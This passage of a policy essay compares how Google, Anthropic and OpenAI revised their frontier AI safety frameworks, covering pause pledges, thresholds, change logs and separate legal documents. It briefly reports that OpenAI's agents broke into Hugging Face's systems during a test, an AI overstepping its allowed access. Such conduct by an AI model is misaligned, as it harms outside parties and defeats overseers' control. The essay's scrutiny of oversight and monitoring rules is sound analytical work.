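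OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements", much as Google later wrote that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. A review on the LessWrong forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credited OpenAI with explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and with giving proper attention to misaligned models inside the company, a subject the beta had covered in one sentence. But the reviewer thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Google's safety cases drew similar criticism.

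One rule in version 2 is firmer than anything in Google's current text. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The word "specified" gives OpenAI some leeway, since writing a standard is easier than meeting it, but readers can tell when the halt applies.

### The reported rewrite

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

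Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described the announced change as a rewrite. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that went beyond the current one. It gave no date for a new version.

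OpenAI introduced detailed rules in that post. Its monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses OpenAI considered riskiest, must now cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule it out within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Google's framework contains no rule as specific as the 30-minute limit.

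OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version since. On 1 September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, training without live internet access, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI also wrote that it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

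OpenAI's practice has therefore become stricter than its framework, much as Google tests more than its framework requires. A company can change a rule in a blog post more easily than in a formal policy, which helps when it has to react within days. But OpenAI could drop the 30-minute rule without publishing a new version of any document. Readers also now need at least four documents to work out which rules apply.

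### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written another document for regulators. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the requirements of California's law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law.

The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas with risk tiers. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, 13 months earlier, so the European code seems to have led OpenAI to restore part of what it had dropped. This change does not appear in the Preparedness Framework.

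Anthropic focuses its policy on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and puts legal requirements that go further into separate compliance documents. Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than the main policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he's right, the document that is easiest to enforce legally has no binding rules for the models Anthropic uses to build its next ones.

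Google has only one framework, so it can't promise more to the public than to regulators. The GovAI reviewer welcomed this, but it may also affect the wording. California requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so a firm promise in Google's only document could become a legal duty. A company with two documents can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one. Google's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "may" to "will" throughout, which could explain some of the vagueness in versions 3.0 and 3.1, though there's no direct evidence of this.

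### The three records side by side

The table compares the whole record of each company, with Google's changes as the earlier sections found them.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 4, from May 2024 to April 2026 | 9, from September 2023 to July 2026 | 2, in December 2023 and April 2025 |
| Main dangers added | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; stealth; manipulation | AI research; help to state weapons programmes; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Misaligned AI inside the company |
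| Main dangers dropped or demoted | Autonomy; expert biology; attacks on weak targets; the higher stealth level | Self-copying models; radiological and nuclear weapons | Persuasion |
| Pausing | From "would" pause or take other steps to no mention | From a pledge not to train or deploy to delays that depend on competitors | From a limit on risk at release to sufficient safeguards; a halt at Critical until it specifies safeguards |
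| What rivals can change | They can lower safeguards; no duty to tell the public | They can raise or lower safeguards; public analysis required | They can lower safeguards; public notice promised |
| Record of changes | First log in 3.1, with six brief entries | Log for every version, usually with reasons | Announcement for version 2; later rules in separate posts |
| Revision just before a launch | 2.0, one day before general release of Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.2, eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Version 2, one day before o3 |
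| Separate legal document | No | Yes | Yes |

Google's record is better on coverage. Its framework has critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation, while version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic also narrowed its weapons thresholds, which used to include radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google widened its own. However, Anthropic covers well-resourced teams that want to invent a new weapon, whom Google has probably left out since it removed its level for experts.

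Google also has the stronger record on the broadest kind of conditional clause. In September 2025, it removed the sentence that made its adoption of the framework depend on other companies. Anthropic made the opposite change five months later, when it stopped promising to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what others did.

Google has the weakest rules on the narrower comparisons with competitors. If a comparison plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic relies on the comparison even partly while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and how this affected its assessment. A competitor's better safeguard can also put pressure on Anthropic to improve, while Google mentions competitors' models only as a reason to do less. If a rival found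 a cheap filter that blocked 99% of dangerous requests and Google's blocked 95%, nothing in Google's framework would require or encourage it to catch up.

Google explains its changes less well than Anthropic does. Anthropic's policy requires it to record the differences whenever it updates the text, and it has also published marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 that show every edit. It doesn't list one for version 3.0, where readers would need it most. The log's entry for that version is two sentences long and links to Anthropic (2026), a post explaining the rewrite. But Anthropic states in the policy's introduction that it has given up a commitment and explains why, whereas Google never told readers that it had removed the pause.

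Anthropic is also more open than Google about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer both approve each Risk Report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Google names no approver and does its yearly check internally. An outside check of procedures could show that Anthropic had skipped a step, but not that its decisions were wise.

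In other places Google is merely vaguer. All three companies want strong security for models that automate AI research, but none promises it unconditionally. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need something close to RAND's level 4 for such models but, like Google, won't commit to that unilaterally. The practical difference may be small, but Anthropic states plainly which part it isn't promising.

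The companies differ little in when they revise their frameworks, since each has published a new version within about a week of releasing a model. They release models so often that this will happen by chance, and a company may want the new rules in force for the new model. Anthropic's May 2025 revision stands out because it changed the security standard that was about to apply to the new model.

### Promising less and retracting less

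A defender of Google could argue that a study of revisions makes either Google or Anthropic look worse than it should. A company that makes bold promises will eventually have to withdraw some, while a cautious company has less to withdraw. Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train dangerous models, and Google dropped a sentence that had always allowed it to do something other than pause. If critics consider only how much a company has weakened its commitments, they will be harshest on the company whose original commitments were strongest.

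A company that has weakened its commitments can still have stronger ones than a company that has kept its commitments unchanged. For example, a company that cuts its promise from twelve safety tests a year to six still promises three times as many as one that has always promised two. Anthropic's current rules on pausing are somewhat similar. They have large gaps, but they specify situations in which Anthropic will delay development, while Google's framework specifies none.

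The same bias affects comparisons of lapses. We know Anthropic was three days late because it had a deadline and published the result. Google may have missed its own three-month schedule by three weeks, or never missed it, and nobody outside the company can tell. Anthropic has admitted more failures than Google, but that is weak evidence that it was less reliable, because the count mostly measures how much each company reveals.

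But retracting a promise does harm that never making it would not, because people may have relied on it. An engineer might have joined Anthropic because of its pledge, or a lawmaker might have thought a law less urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If a pledge attracts staff and puts pressure on competitors, dropping it harms people who acted on it. Google's vaguer aims probably led fewer people to act.

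Google also retracted more than the argument implies. It started with modest aims but still withdrew the testing interval, the autonomy level, the tenfold cost figure, the names of its councils and the pause. The low starting point made each loss smaller, since Google withdrew aims and examples more often than promises. But losing a firm rule matters more when a company has few of them.

The effect of the bolder promises on safety is less clear. In 2026 all three companies slowed down. Google held Argon back from the public for about two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and withheld a later model, and Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this after dropping its pledge, and Google after deleting the pause from its framework, which supports Shah and Farquhar's view that a framework can affect behaviour without binding anyone. But OpenAI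 named its Critical threshold as one of two reasons for slowing down, so a written threshold mattered in at least one case.

These delays were short, though, and each company chose the length of its own. A pledge is meant for the case where safeguards would take a year and competitors won't wait, which is also where Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strongest. But its six-week delay suggests it could have kept a limited promise, such as to pause for up to two months if its safeguards weren't ready, even if no other company paused. Such a promise would be compatible with Amodei's view. He still considers a general halt to AI development neither possible nor desirable, and wants laws that would slow all companies together.

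Another weakness of the argument from a low baseline is that the three companies once accepted the same baseline. At Seoul, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't contain. Google's own framework was weaker than that from the start. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level comes closest to keeping the promise. Anthropic openly replaced the promise with conditions about competitors, and Google removed its nearest wording without explaining why.
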